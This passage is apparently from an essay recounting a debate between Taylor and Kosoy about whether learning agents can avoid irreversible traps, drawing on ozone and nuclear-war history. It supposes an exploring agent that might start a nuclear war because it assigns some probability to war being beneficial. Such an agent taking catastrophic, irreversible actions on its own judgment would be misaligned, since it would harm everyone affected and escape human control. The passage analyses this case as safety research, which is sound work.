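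Luck also played a part. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that industry might have based its products on bromine instead of chlorine. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently, and he thought using it would have caused a catastrophic ozone hole over the whole planet in the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause.

On nuclear war, Taylor said that exploring our current situation fully would include starting wars to test theories of deterrence. Kosoy answered that this was the opposite of what she meant. Humanity has already learned enough from safer experience to know that nuclear war is a bad idea, and she wanted to describe the environments in which such knowledge reliably arrives in time. (Her condition on a sequence of ever more powerful learners was an attempt at this.)

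Taylor then asked about an agent that assigns 5% probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war would be beneficial, perhaps because it would eliminate other destructive technologies. An agent using Thompson sampling would start a war with 5% probability each time it drew a hypothesis. Kosoy expected a suitable agent to discard the pro-war hypothesis first, because the agent's initial, peaceful policy would do much worse under that hypothesis than under the alternative. Her fixed-point formula behaves this way. If peace achieves only half the attainable value under the pro-war hypothesis, then with β = 5 the formula cuts that hypothesis's probability from 5% to about 0.4%. The reduction again comes from what the agent stands to lose, not from anything it has learned about war.

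The dates of three warnings give a rough test of whether knowledge arrives before the danger does:

| Danger | Within reach | First clear warning |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear explosion ignites the atmosphere | 1945 | 1942, from calculations |
| CFCs destroy the ozone layer | About 1930 | 1974, from chemistry |
| Smoke from a nuclear war blocks sunlight and ruins harvests | 1950s | Early 1980s, from models |

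The first warning came in time, but that danger turned out not to exist. The other two came decades late. Humanity avoided disaster because ozone loss is slow and reversible, and because no one had started a nuclear war, for reasons unrelated to the warning. Three hand-picked cases can't settle the question, but they fit a world where many mistakes are survivable better than one where warnings reliably come in time.

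### Why effects might stay local

Taylor herself gave the most specific reasons to think that many traps are avoidable. The laws of physics are the same everywhere, so what people learn in one place applies in another. Effects are local, and most of them fade into heat or noise. The long-run effects of an earthquake, for example, depend mainly on how much production and health the area lost. Small things often behave like large ones, so a city can serve as a model of a nation. Where a small change has large and predictable effects, as in a computer, an agent usually built and maintains the system, and at least some agents can understand it.

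Kosoy found these principles reasonable. She read those about locality, fading effects and the presence of many agents as a special case of recoverability. In her view, the world is effectively reversible for humanity as a whole, as long as no one applies too much "optimization power", which is roughly how far a policy departs from some normal baseline. Physics isn't reversible, but a long-lasting energy source like the sun lets people repair a great deal. She also thought the condition might allow permanent damage if it stays in one place and there is enough room elsewhere.

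New infectious diseases and invasive species are clear exceptions, because they spread instead of fading. Other agents can also make actions irreversible by remembering them. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that if an agent can't erase the memories of others, its environment is irreversible by design, and that if it can, standard learning theory fails in other ways. The proviso about optimization power also excludes the agents for which a guarantee would matter most, those that can make plans far outside normal behaviour.

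Our world may not belong to any class that a real agent can use. As Kosoy notes, an agent with limited computing power can only consider hypotheses simple enough to plan with, and the world is more complicated than that. We then need to know whether a simplified model that meets one of the conditions is accurate about the dangers, because a model can predict nearly everything correctly and still omit a switch that triggers a trap.

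Taylor objected to the idea that an algorithm would be safe to run in our world if it works only in environments where knowledge arrives in time. She had no objection to studying such environments. Another century of survival would not be enough to decide between her view and Kosoy's, but historians could test hers by listing the known global dangers, including those that turned out to be harmless, and dating each one as in the table. If safe, small-scale evidence nearly always came before anyone could cause the disaster, she would have reason to trust the condition more. Kosoy's position would be weaker if the list contained many narrow escapes that depended on luck, or if it became easy for a few people to cause damage that spreads and lasts.
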